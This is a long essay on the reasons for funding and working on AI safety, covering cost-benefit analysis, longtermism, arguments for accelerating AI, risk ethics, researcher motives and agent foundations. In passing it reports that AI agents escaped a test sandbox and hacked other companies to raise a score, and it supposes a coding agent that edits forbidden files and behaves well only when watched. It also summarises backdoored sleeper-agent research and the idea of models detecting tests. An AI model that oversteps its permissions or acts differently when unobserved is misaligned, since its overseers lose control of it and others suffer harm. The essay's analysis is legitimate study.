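Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments cannot use the best-known longtermist argument, because it "overshoots". Longtermists want to show that governments should do more to prevent catastrophes. But if it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, even a tiny cut in risk justifies almost any sacrifice by the present generation. A government that believed this might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or keep trained colonists permanently sealed underground, ready to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this, and would soon lose most citizens' support.

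They instead recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. It relies on the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses a range that starts at $7 million, with a main figure of $11.8 million.

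Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take three of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the total is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85 per cent per decade. They then list measures that the United States could take for less than $400 billion over ten years, and they claim that these would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe on this scale would kill at least five people in every nine, so each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 points. The benefit is therefore

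0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 American lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit by 7 per cent a year, as if the government paid the whole cost at the start and the risk fell only at the end of the decade. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes the test even if nobody else is counted. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the government is seriously underspending, and that even an entirely selfish American should want it to spend more.

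The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large number of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar, but on their own figures a catastrophe would otherwise happen in only 18 or 19 worlds in a thousand, so the programme would have to prevent about one in eighteen catastrophes. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points would require it to prevent more than a quarter.

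The measures for which Shulman and Thornley give costs total about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for defences against pandemics, such as prototype vaccines and a network that would check water for new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley can justify these defences by pointing to the damage that COVID-19 did, without forecasting an unprecedented disaster, but there is no similar record of damage from AI to justify spending on AI safety.

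Even so, if lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion on AI safety only needs to lower the decade's risk by one in 65,000 to be worthwhile. That is about 0.15 per cent of the decade's AI risk, if we spread Ord's 10 per cent evenly over the century. The main doubt is how much extra money would add, since the field will spend $10 billion over ten years anyway if 80,000 Hours' upper estimate of $1 billion a year is right.

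A government's test is also much easier to pass than a donor's. If the programme lowers the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million people worldwide at $80,000 each, about twenty times the cost of saving a life with bednets. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, each life still costs $16,000. So even if Shulman and Thornley are right about what the United States should spend, an effective altruist who counts only living people can still be right to give her own money to malaria charities.

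They also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this policy, because the most promising ways of reducing existential risk also pass the cost-benefit test. Once those are in place, further measures add less because they overlap with the earlier ones. In their example, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, which would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. But if a detection network had already halved the chance that an outbreak leads to catastrophe, safer laboratories would reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

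The main exception is refuges, which would save hardly anybody now alive but could let a few survivors rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists persuade their fellow citizens to pay for them, and calculate that $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. Apart from this, they want longtermists to stick to cost-benefit analysis when advising governments, in private as well as in public.

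Ord disagreed in a discussion on the EA Forum. He pointed out that we can believe people matter equally wherever they were born without believing that a government may take everything from its own citizens to help foreigners. Similarly, a longtermist can accept limits on what the state may demand of the present generation. He also thought that many people have reasons besides the number of future lives to regard extinction as especially bad. Someone might feel, for example, that we would betray the ten thousand generations before us by being the last. He suggested spending perhaps 1 per cent of the world's income on existential risks in the long run, which he didn't think was an extreme sacrifice.

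The chapter's defence was that such arguments don't tell a government where to stop. A minister who feels loyal to her ancestors still doesn't know whether to pay $1 billion for a given cut in risk, but she can use cost-benefit analysis to decide. Ord seems right that longtermists can avoid extreme demands, but they do it by adding limits that aren't based on the size of the future.

### Does AI safety need longtermism?

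Effective altruists have argued about whether to mention future generations at all. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) complained that they were asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000 when AI might kill the people they were asking within decades. He cited a forecast that gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

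Alexander thought that longtermism rarely changes what anyone should do. To find a case where it might, he imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. But he doubted that anyone could ever lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty.

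Neel Nanda, whom 80,000 Hours had helped move into AI safety, offered a simplified pitch the same year. He argued that anyone who accepts at least a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in their lifetime, and at least a 0.1 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, has enough reason to act on EA's main recommendations. He thought that newcomers would listen to only a limited number of strange ideas, so it was better to talk to them about the danger than about moral philosophy.

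Critics answered that to justify working on a large danger, people also need a plan that is likely to reduce it, and need to know that the plan is better than the alternatives. A campaigner against factory farming, for example, can also say that her problem is huge and neglected.

One contributor to the EA Forum roughly compared the cost of saving a life through different causes. If spending $100 million a year for thirty years removed 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk from AI, it would save 8 million living people for $3 billion, or $375 each. The contributor put bednets at $4,500 per life, twelve times as much, and work on animal welfare at around $450 for the equivalent of a human life. These estimates are too rough for the difference between $375 and $450 to matter, and the contributor concluded that a strong preference for existential risk may depend on caring about future people. If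 the field now spends $1 billion a year, the figure for AI is also out of date, because the $3 billion would be spent in three years and further spending will probably achieve less per dollar.

The comparison with animals depends on which person-affecting view we use. Some farmed chickens live for only about forty days, so a campaign for better conditions will mostly help birds that have not hatched yet. On the strictest view, the campaign gets almost no credit for helping them. But someone who gives great weight to animals now suffering has to consider that human extinction would end factory farming, and may find preventing extinction less obviously good.

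Alexander and Nanda's approach works best for extinction. *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* points out that existential risks also include disasters that everyone survives, such as the permanent adoption of bad values or an end to technological progress. A worldwide dictatorship would deprive living people of their freedom for perhaps forty years each, and their descendants for a million years. Commenters replied that a dictatorship or a collapse of technology would also be dreadful for people alive now. That is true, but many other problems are dreadful for them too. If only people alive now are counted, preventing a permanent dictatorship has to be weighed against solving those problems, such as ending an ordinary dictatorship.

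In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill raised a different worry, that people who join the cause to protect themselves may leave it when their interests change. In particular, he thought that some would hear how much good AI could do them, decide that the risk was small by comparison, and want to build it faster. He compared the simplified pitch to telling people to eat less meat for their health. They may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat.

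### The case for going faster

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, reaches the conclusion MacAskill feared. He expects advanced AI to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to billions of living people, and he thinks we can't predict its effects over millions of years. He also denies that an AI takeover would be an astronomical loss. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but AI systems that killed us could build their own civilisation and settle space. On his view, the stakes are the lives of the 8 billion people alive today, which count both for and against accelerating AI, because an AI able to kill everyone could also cure diseases.

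Barnett would accept a delay of one year if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a delay of ten years that lowered it by one point. An example shows where the line falls. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Assume that AI launched today has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion of us and would otherwise put an end to nearly all deaths, and that another year of safety research would cut the chance to 9 per cent. The expected deaths are

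launch now: 10% × 8,000 million = 800 million

launch in a year: 62 million + 9% × 7,938 million ≈ 776 million

Suppose launching an advanced AI now carries a 10 per cent risk of killing all 8 billion people alive, but would otherwise prevent deaths from disease and other ordinary causes. If we wait a year, 62 million people will die from those causes. If a year of safety research lowers the risk to 9 per cent, waiting still saves 24 million lives on balance. If the research lowers the risk only to 9.5 per cent, waiting leads to 816 million expected deaths, compared with 800 million from launching now, so launching now would save more lives. Waiting saves lives on balance only if the research lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

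On these assumptions, reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about seventeen months. When Bostrom counted future generations in *Astronomical Waste*, the same reduction justified a delay of over ten million years.

The example assumes that AI would save everyone who dies during the year. Slow clinical trials make little difference, because delaying a cure by a year misses a year's deaths whenever the cure arrives. Whether AI can reverse ageing matters much more, because many of the people who die each year are old. If better medicine would give each person who dies an average of ten more years, and a catastrophe would take an average of forty from everyone, the break-even point falls to about 0.2 points. The argument for haste is therefore much weaker without radical life extension.

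Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that AI will provide it. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. If medicine kept everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average, compared with 40 now. Launching superintelligence with a chance x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

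(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

In Bostrom's calculation, launching AI now gives people alive today a longer expected life than never launching it, provided the risk that it kills them is below 97 per cent. If AI added only twenty years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom has told critics that the calculation doesn't show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The calculation also compares only launching now and never launching, and waiting is usually better than either when the risk is high and safety research is making progress.

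A second model therefore asks how long to wait. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where each year of research removes a fixed share of whatever risk remains:

| Risk if launched today | Research removes 10% of the risk each year | Research removes 50% each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch at once | wait 7 months |
| 20% | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years |
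| 80% | wait 13.8 years | wait 4.6 years |

The shorter waits are largely due to a simplification in the model, which gives children and pensioners the same one in 40 chance of dying each year. This produces the right average life expectancy, but it also implies that 200 million people will die in the first year, more than three times the real number. If we use the actual death rate instead, the wait for a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress rises from eight months to about ten years. Most people alive today can reasonably wait longer than the model implies.

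Bostrom recognises that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. He thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. Many old people care about their grandchildren, who have more to lose from haste, but younger people also care about their parents, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

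He advises developing the technology quickly, then pausing before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn most once they had the actual system to study, so a pause of a few months or years then could achieve more than an equal delay now. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret military programmes, or end with a sudden leap because computers had kept improving during it. The plan also depends on developers being willing to stop when the system is ready to use.

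Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper's calculations in support of acceleration and forget how much those calculations leave out. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse counting only people alive today as the whole of ethics, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. The paper says that it does not by itself imply any policy.

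Barnett's case for speed also depends on the factual claims that the risk of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that cars, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and corrected the faults. A commenter replied that it is harder to adapt to a technology that changes very quickly, so Barnett's argument supports gradual progress rather than acceleration. People also couldn't learn from the accident in dispute, because it would leave no survivors.

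Self-interest could make safety research less useful than it looks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity to take, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. It warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. A developer who would have waited at a 20 per cent risk might launch as soon as a new technique cut it to 10 per cent, even though another two years of work would have cut it to 2 per cent.

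But most safety research doesn't require anyone to wait. In Bostrom's model, people facing an initial risk of 50 per cent can launch more than five years sooner if research removes half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth. Nanda has since agreed that long pauses look much worse to someone who isn't a longtermist. He still thinks his own work on interpretability is worth doing on most moral views.

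## Duty, self-protection and professional reasons

Many people who want AI to be safe have never compared it with other causes such as malaria. Some think that companies have no right to risk other people's lives. Others are afraid for themselves or their children, and some just want software that does what they ask.

### Risk without consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. He asks his passenger, who is travelling with her two closest relatives, whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has an even stronger duty not to release a system that might kill everyone. A new AI system could do much more good than saving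 five minutes, but the company is risking eight billion lives instead of four. Nobody knows the odds, and the company, unlike the driver, has not asked the people whose lives it is risking.

The simplest principle behind this judgement, that everyone has a right not to face a risk of death without consenting to it, would forbid almost everything. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that we may run somebody over on the way to work or give a friend the flu, so we can't tell whether an act is wrong just from the fact that it endangers others. Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter, and would let the driver try a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. We also can't just fix a maximum probability. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* calls it implausible to draw such a line without considering the benefits, and most of us accept that an ambulance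 may drive faster than a taxi.

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder argues that we can still determine which risks are acceptable under an ethics based on rights. One test is whether people share the risks and benefits. Drivers endanger one another about equally, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and the law requires licences and insurance. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot shares the risk of an AI catastrophe, but doesn't expose people in California to any comparable risk.

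Governments may have duties too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that states are obliged to regulate AI because human rights treaties protect the right to life.

Contractualism is another way to reach a similar conclusion. In T. M. Scanlon's version, as summarised by the philosopher Jussi Suikkanen, an action is right if we could justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Contractualists usually compare people's objections one at a time, without adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one person's death.

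Suppose a company could release a model in March, or finish its safety tests and release it in September. Releasing it in March would raise everyone's chance of dying by one in a thousand, and everyone on Earth could object to that. Customers could object to waiting because they would have a slightly worse chatbot for six months, but their objection is much weaker, so the company should wait.

The answer may change if the model would also cure a cancer. A patient who will die before September has a much stronger objection to waiting than a healthy person has to a risk of one in a thousand. If we compare only what each person can expect beforehand, the patient's objection prevails, even though releasing the model early would kill eight million people in expectation. Suikkanen thinks we should consider the harms that actually happen as well as the risks people face, which gives more weight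 to those who would die in the catastrophe. A defender of rights could say that the patient has no right to a cure that endangers everybody else. Under contractualism, it is therefore clearly wrong to take grave risks for convenience, but the verdict is less clear when lives depend on going ahead.

Asking for everyone's consent isn't practical either. A patient can refuse an operation, but if each of eight billion people could veto a new technology, none would be introduced. Häggström suggests democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says we have had no such elections. Even if the United States held one, people in other countries, such as the farmer in Malawi, would have no vote.

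The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. He put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. If he is right, the wide disagreement between forecasters is a reason against release, whereas in a comparison of causes it only makes the result less certain.

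### Who has the duty

The duty not to endanger people applies to those who create the danger, such as the head of an AI company and, to some extent, its engineers and investors. A nurse who has never worked on AI isn't endangering anybody, and she does nothing wrong by remaining a nurse. Even an AI company can fulfil this duty without doing alignment research if it doesn't build the dangerous system.

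Companies often answer that if they stopped, somebody else would build superintelligence. Häggström accepts this as a partial explanation of their behaviour but not as an excuse. Effective altruists care a great deal about what would have happened otherwise when they compare careers, but a getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had another driver available. A company would have a better defence if it could show that its involvement lowers the risk for everyone. Häggström recalls that OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI began out of distrust of OpenAI, but they can't all be the safest company to build superintelligence.

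Contractualism requires much less of a donor than of a developer. The AMF in the title of Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. A contractualist might donate to it because tiny benefits to many people can't together outweigh one person's life, which is much the same reason Heikkinen gives for rejecting the stakes principle. If $4,000 buys nets for a thousand children and saves one of them, each child's chance of dying falls by one in a thousand. Each child then has a claim to the money 25 million times as strong as that of someone whose risk would fall by one in 25 billion if it went to AI safety. So a contractualist can think it wrong for a company to take risks with AI and still give all her money to malaria charities.

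### Children and religious teaching

Parents owe their own children more than they owe strangers. This gives them a reason to want AI to be safe, but seldom a duty to work on it. One more researcher makes very little difference to whether a particular child survives, and most parents can protect their children better with a car seat or a vaccination. A parent who helps build dangerous systems is in a different position, because her own children are among the people she is putting at risk.

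The Catholic Church bases its teaching about AI on human dignity. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued in January 2025, two Vatican departments taught that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God and doesn't depend on skill or intelligence. They also warned that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of humanity. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed in May 2026. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the encyclical is about "safeguarding the human person", and Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers.

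*In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (USCCB, 2026), a report from the American bishops' conference, quotes the teaching that "every person is unique and irreplaceable". Someone who believes this has a reason to object when a company accepts deaths for the sake of progress, and just as much reason to object when an employer uses AI to treat workers as interchangeable. The teaching therefore supports work on AI ethics at least as much as work on alignment. People who don't believe in God may reject the premise that people are made in his image, although many of them believe in human dignity for other reasons. At least one AI company took an interest in the encyclical. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its presentation in the Vatican.

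### Protecting oneself

A young person might work on AI safety because she doesn't want to die. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, estimated how much danger he was in as a 23-year-old man in Britain. He combined a forecast of when AGI would arrive with Carlsmith's estimate, which he gave as a 7.9 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. That gave him a 3.7 per cent chance of dying from AI within thirty years. British mortality tables gave him a 5.3 per cent chance of dying from anything else. AI therefore accounted for

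3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) ≈ 41%

of his risk of dying young. He reckoned that no other single cause made up more than a quarter of the 5.3 per cent, or about 1.3 per cent, so AI was the likeliest.

As a commenter noticed, the comparison is flawed because Carlsmith's estimate includes catastrophes in which people lose control of the world but stay alive. If only a third of these killed everyone, the chance of dying from AI would fall to 1.2 per cent, about the same as the limit for any other cause. Other readers objected to comparing a guess about an unprecedented event with figures based on counted deaths. The writer replied that the mortality tables are also a forecast, because they will stay accurate only if medicine doesn't improve and no war or pandemic interferes.

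Even if his estimate is right, it doesn't give him a selfish reason to become a researcher. Suppose that his whole career would lower the risk of a catastrophe by one in a million, and that he would otherwise live for another sixty years. His own expected gain is

60 years / 1,000,000 ≈ 32 minutes

He could do more for himself by wearing a seat belt. The same career would save 8,000 other people in expectation, which may be an excellent reason to choose it, but not a selfish one. He would also keep the half-hour's worth of protection if he became a banker and somebody else did the research. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist agreed in a comment that personal benefit doesn't justify the work, and said that he does it for its consequences for other people and that thinking about his own death helps motivate him.

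Self-interest is a better reason for people acting together. If a million citizens each pay a little towards research that lowers everyone's risk by one percentage point, each of them gains about seven months of expected life. But a citizen who refuses to pay gains the same seven months, which is a familiar argument for funding it through taxes. A few individuals, such as the head of a leading AI company, might be able to change the risk by a percentage point alone, but they also stand to gain the most money and fame from going ahead with AI development.

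### Products that do what people ask

A customer who asks an AI system for a summary expects a summary, just as someone who buys a dishwasher expects it to wash dishes. An AI system that does something else is defective, and its makers have ordinary professional and commercial reasons to fix it.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is an early example. The company's earlier model, GPT-3, had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. When somebody asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it could respond with a list of similar requests, because such requests often come in lists. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to follow instructions instead. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3,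 which had 175 billion. A company could get more useful answers from a model less than a hundredth of the size, so it had a good reason to pay for alignment research whatever its views on extinction.

By 2026 the defects were more serious. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a test of their cybersecurity skills. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause training its models.

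An AI agent that breaks into a company to raise its test score has ignored limits that people set, but it hasn't shown that it could take over the world. A business would still not want to give such an agent access to its accounts, even if the worst it could do was break the law and cause expensive damage. Such a breach therefore strengthens the commercial case for alignment more directly than the case based on extinction risk.

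Commercial reasons apply mainly to companies and their employees, and they cover only the losses a company expects to bear. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test, so without lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity, OpenAI would have had less reason to care about the damage. A defect can even be profitable, since a chatbot that flatters people may sell better than an honest one. Professional standards can go further, because an engineer may refuse to approve a dangerous product that would make money, but her refusal keeps it off the market only if the company listens to her.

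### The reasons that researchers give

Three of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, none of them an effective altruist, have given different reasons for doing so. Geoffrey Hinton helped to invent the methods behind today's systems. In May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers and that he partly regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Häggström rejects this reply as an excuse, but Hinton evidently feels some responsibility if he needs consoling, so his reason belongs with the duties of people who create a risk.

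Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, founded the safety organisation LawZero in 2025. In *Introducing LawZero* he compares AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with his children, grandchild and students in the car. He writes that he is motivated by love for children rather than fear for himself. His motive is partly a special obligation to his own family, but he extends his concern to everyone's children.

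Stuart Russell has often treated safety as part of doing AI research properly. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he wrote that alignment is an intrinsic part of AI, much as containment is an intrinsic part of nuclear fusion research. In a 2017 TED talk, he described a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family's cat for dinner, and said that one such accident would end the domestic robot industry. Russell also worries about humanity losing control of AI, and effective altruists have helped to fund his work.

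The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 offers a larger sample. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the next day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text, along with comments from signatories, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that once AI systems can do AI research, progress may become too fast for people to understand or control, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

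The letter's main reason is collective self-protection, since everyone would be safer if all the companies could slow down together, but each would lose by doing so alone. It doesn't mention future generations or compare AI with other causes. Leo Gao of OpenAI put the case for self-protection most directly, writing that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Jason Wolfe appealed to something closer to consent, arguing that democratic processes should set the pace of progress and that voters need better information. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote that having no plan for a slowdown would be "negligent", a professional's word for a failure of care.

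Xerxes, a DeepMind researcher, wrote that he had devoted his career to safety because AI could go very well or very badly for humanity. He added that we can test whether a system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. An effective altruist or an engineer with no interest in the movement could have written the same thing.

We can't tell from these comments how common each reason is. Mowshowitz thinks the letter's wording was deliberately ambiguous so that people with different views of the danger could sign. One count on the first evening found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and a company may find a slowdown more appealing if its rivals have to slow down too.

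Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and a joint statement about its potential to improve commutes would look bad. His complaint relies on the same professional standard as Ball's comment but leads to a much stronger demand.

### A fix for today's product

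These reasons can all support the same work, such as finding out why OpenAI's agents broke out of their test. But when a fix works only on the current product, they no longer all support the same course of action.

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that sometimes changes files it has no permission to touch. The engineers collect examples of the fault and retrain the agent until it happens once in 100,000 tasks instead of once in 1,000. This satisfies the customers, but the training may have taught the agent to leave those files alone only when somebody is likely to check. The present agent isn't capable enough for this to matter much, but a more capable one might be able to detect when nobody is checking.

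Researchers at Anthropic discussed a similar problem in 2023, at a meeting attended by a reporter from the news site Vox. Evan Hubinger was planning to train a model to deceive its users and then test whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, suggested that training might remove naive deception simply because such deception is inefficient. That would leave open whether training also removes more sophisticated deception. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that bad behaviour they had hidden in models could survive standard safety training, and that it persisted most in the largest models. Because they put the behaviour there deliberately, the result doesn't show that it would arise on its own.

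More testing may not reveal the problem. Häggström argues that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model that can recognise a test can behave well until the test ends.

A bank that uses the coding agent is buying this year's product, so it has no commercial reason to pay for anything beyond the fix. Someone who cares only about her own survival would like a solution for later systems, but would prefer that someone else spend a career finding it. The company has a duty to find one if it intends to build those systems, though it could decide not to build them. Like the former doctor's method for making chatbots follow instructions, the fix could earn money that speeds up development of the successor, leaving less time to solve the harder problem.

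## Researchers drawn by the philosophical questions

A mathematician might take on a hard problem in AI safety out of curiosity alone. He might want to know how anyone could tell what a machine will do when nobody is checking, even if the answer saved no lives. Some people in the field have described their own motives in similar terms, usually alongside other reasons.

Aaronson, who proposed the Faust parameter, had spent his career on the theory of quantum computers when readers of his blog began pressing him to work on alignment. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), he said he had never thought very powerful AI impossible, but had kept his distance because he couldn't see what to do about it. He asked "is there a concrete problem that I can make progress on?" rather than, as people expected, whether he could help save the world. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety group, told him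 that there was, and in 2022 Aaronson joined the company on leave from his university.

OpenAI's case relied heavily on a 1990 theorem from Aaronson's own field. It implies that aliens who play perfect chess could convince us that White can always force a win, if that is true, even though we could never work it out ourselves and had no reason to trust them. We would ask them a series of cleverly chosen questions and do a little arithmetic on the answers, and if they were lying, we would almost certainly catch them. OpenAI's researchers hoped that a person could question an untrustworthy AI in the same way.

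Aaronson never got beyond the analogy. The theorem applies because "White can force a win" is a mathematical statement, and he had no mathematical statement of what it means for an AI to love humanity. He made more progress on a smaller problem. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, and he found a way to replace the random numbers with ones that only look random, so that somebody with a secret key can later recognise the text, without changing the quality of the writing. OpenAI never used the method, partly because it feared losing customers, but Google DeepMind has put a very similar one into its Gemini models. The method is more useful for catching students who cheat than for preventing human extinction. Aaronson advises researchers to start with a problem that is "more annoying than existential", because they are more likely to solve it.

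### A reasoner inside its own world

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. One of its topics is agents that are part of the world they reason about. A chess program's moves can't damage the computer it runs on, but a robot deciding whether to unplug a cable has a harder task, because the cable may be its own. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who were then at MIRI, describes the problems such an agent faces.

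According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), an embedded agent has no sharp boundary with its environment, is smaller than that environment, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. Textbook theories of rational choice leave all of this out. For example, they usually assume the agent can consider every way the world might be. But no agent can hold a complete model of a world that includes it, because the model would have to contain a model of itself, and so on without end.

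Reasoning about oneself leads to stranger trouble. Suppose a program has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It has a copy of its own code, and it chooses by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. It begins by looking for a proof of this statement:

S: if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.

If the program found a proof of S, it would take the $5 and not the $10. S would then be true, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The program can therefore prove that if S is provable, S is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that any statement with this property is provable. So a proof of S exists, and if the program searches for long enough, it will find the proof and take the $5.

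Any child offered a choice between $5 and $10 would take the $10. She knows what would happen if she took it, even when she doesn't. The "if" here can't be the one used in formal logic, which makes every claim about what follows from an untaken choice true. Philosophers have long argued about what statements about untaken choices mean when the chooser is a person. Someone who enjoys the puzzle can work on it without deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is.

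MIRI's best-known result on these questions is logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims while the reasoner is still working on them. For example, a person who can't work out some distant digit of π will say that the chance it is a 7 is one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 and every falsehood a probability of 0. MIRI admitted that machine-learning researchers had no use for logical induction, but was excited by it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign such probabilities.

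### Learning what somebody wants

Companies often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A common method gives each option a score, s, and predicts that a person will choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose an assistant is learning how Maya likes to spend her evenings by giving each activity a score. She chooses running over studying 70 per cent of the time, and studying over television 70 per cent of the time. From this, the method predicts that she will choose running over television 84 per cent of the time. But she chooses television over running 70 per cent of the time. No set of scores fits all three results. The best compromise gives all three activities the same score, which implies that Maya doesn't care what she does, although she has a clear preference within every pair.

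A group can produce the same result as Maya even if each person in it is consistent. If one person ranks running first, then studying, then television, another ranks them studying, television, running, and a third ranks them television, running, studying, then two of the three prefer running to studying, two prefer studying to television, and two prefer television to running.

Maya's wishes may also change. If the assistant keeps suggesting undemanding programmes, after a year she may want nothing else, and it will then satisfy her perfectly. An assistant that serves her original wishes might never let her grow out of them, but one that serves her later wishes has a reason to make her easy to please.

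In his 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguished several things an AI might follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, what she would want if well informed, and what is good for her. For example, a person might tell an AI assistant to make her study, reveal a preference for television, and be better off going for a run. Gabriel thought the main task was to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to look for the one true morality.

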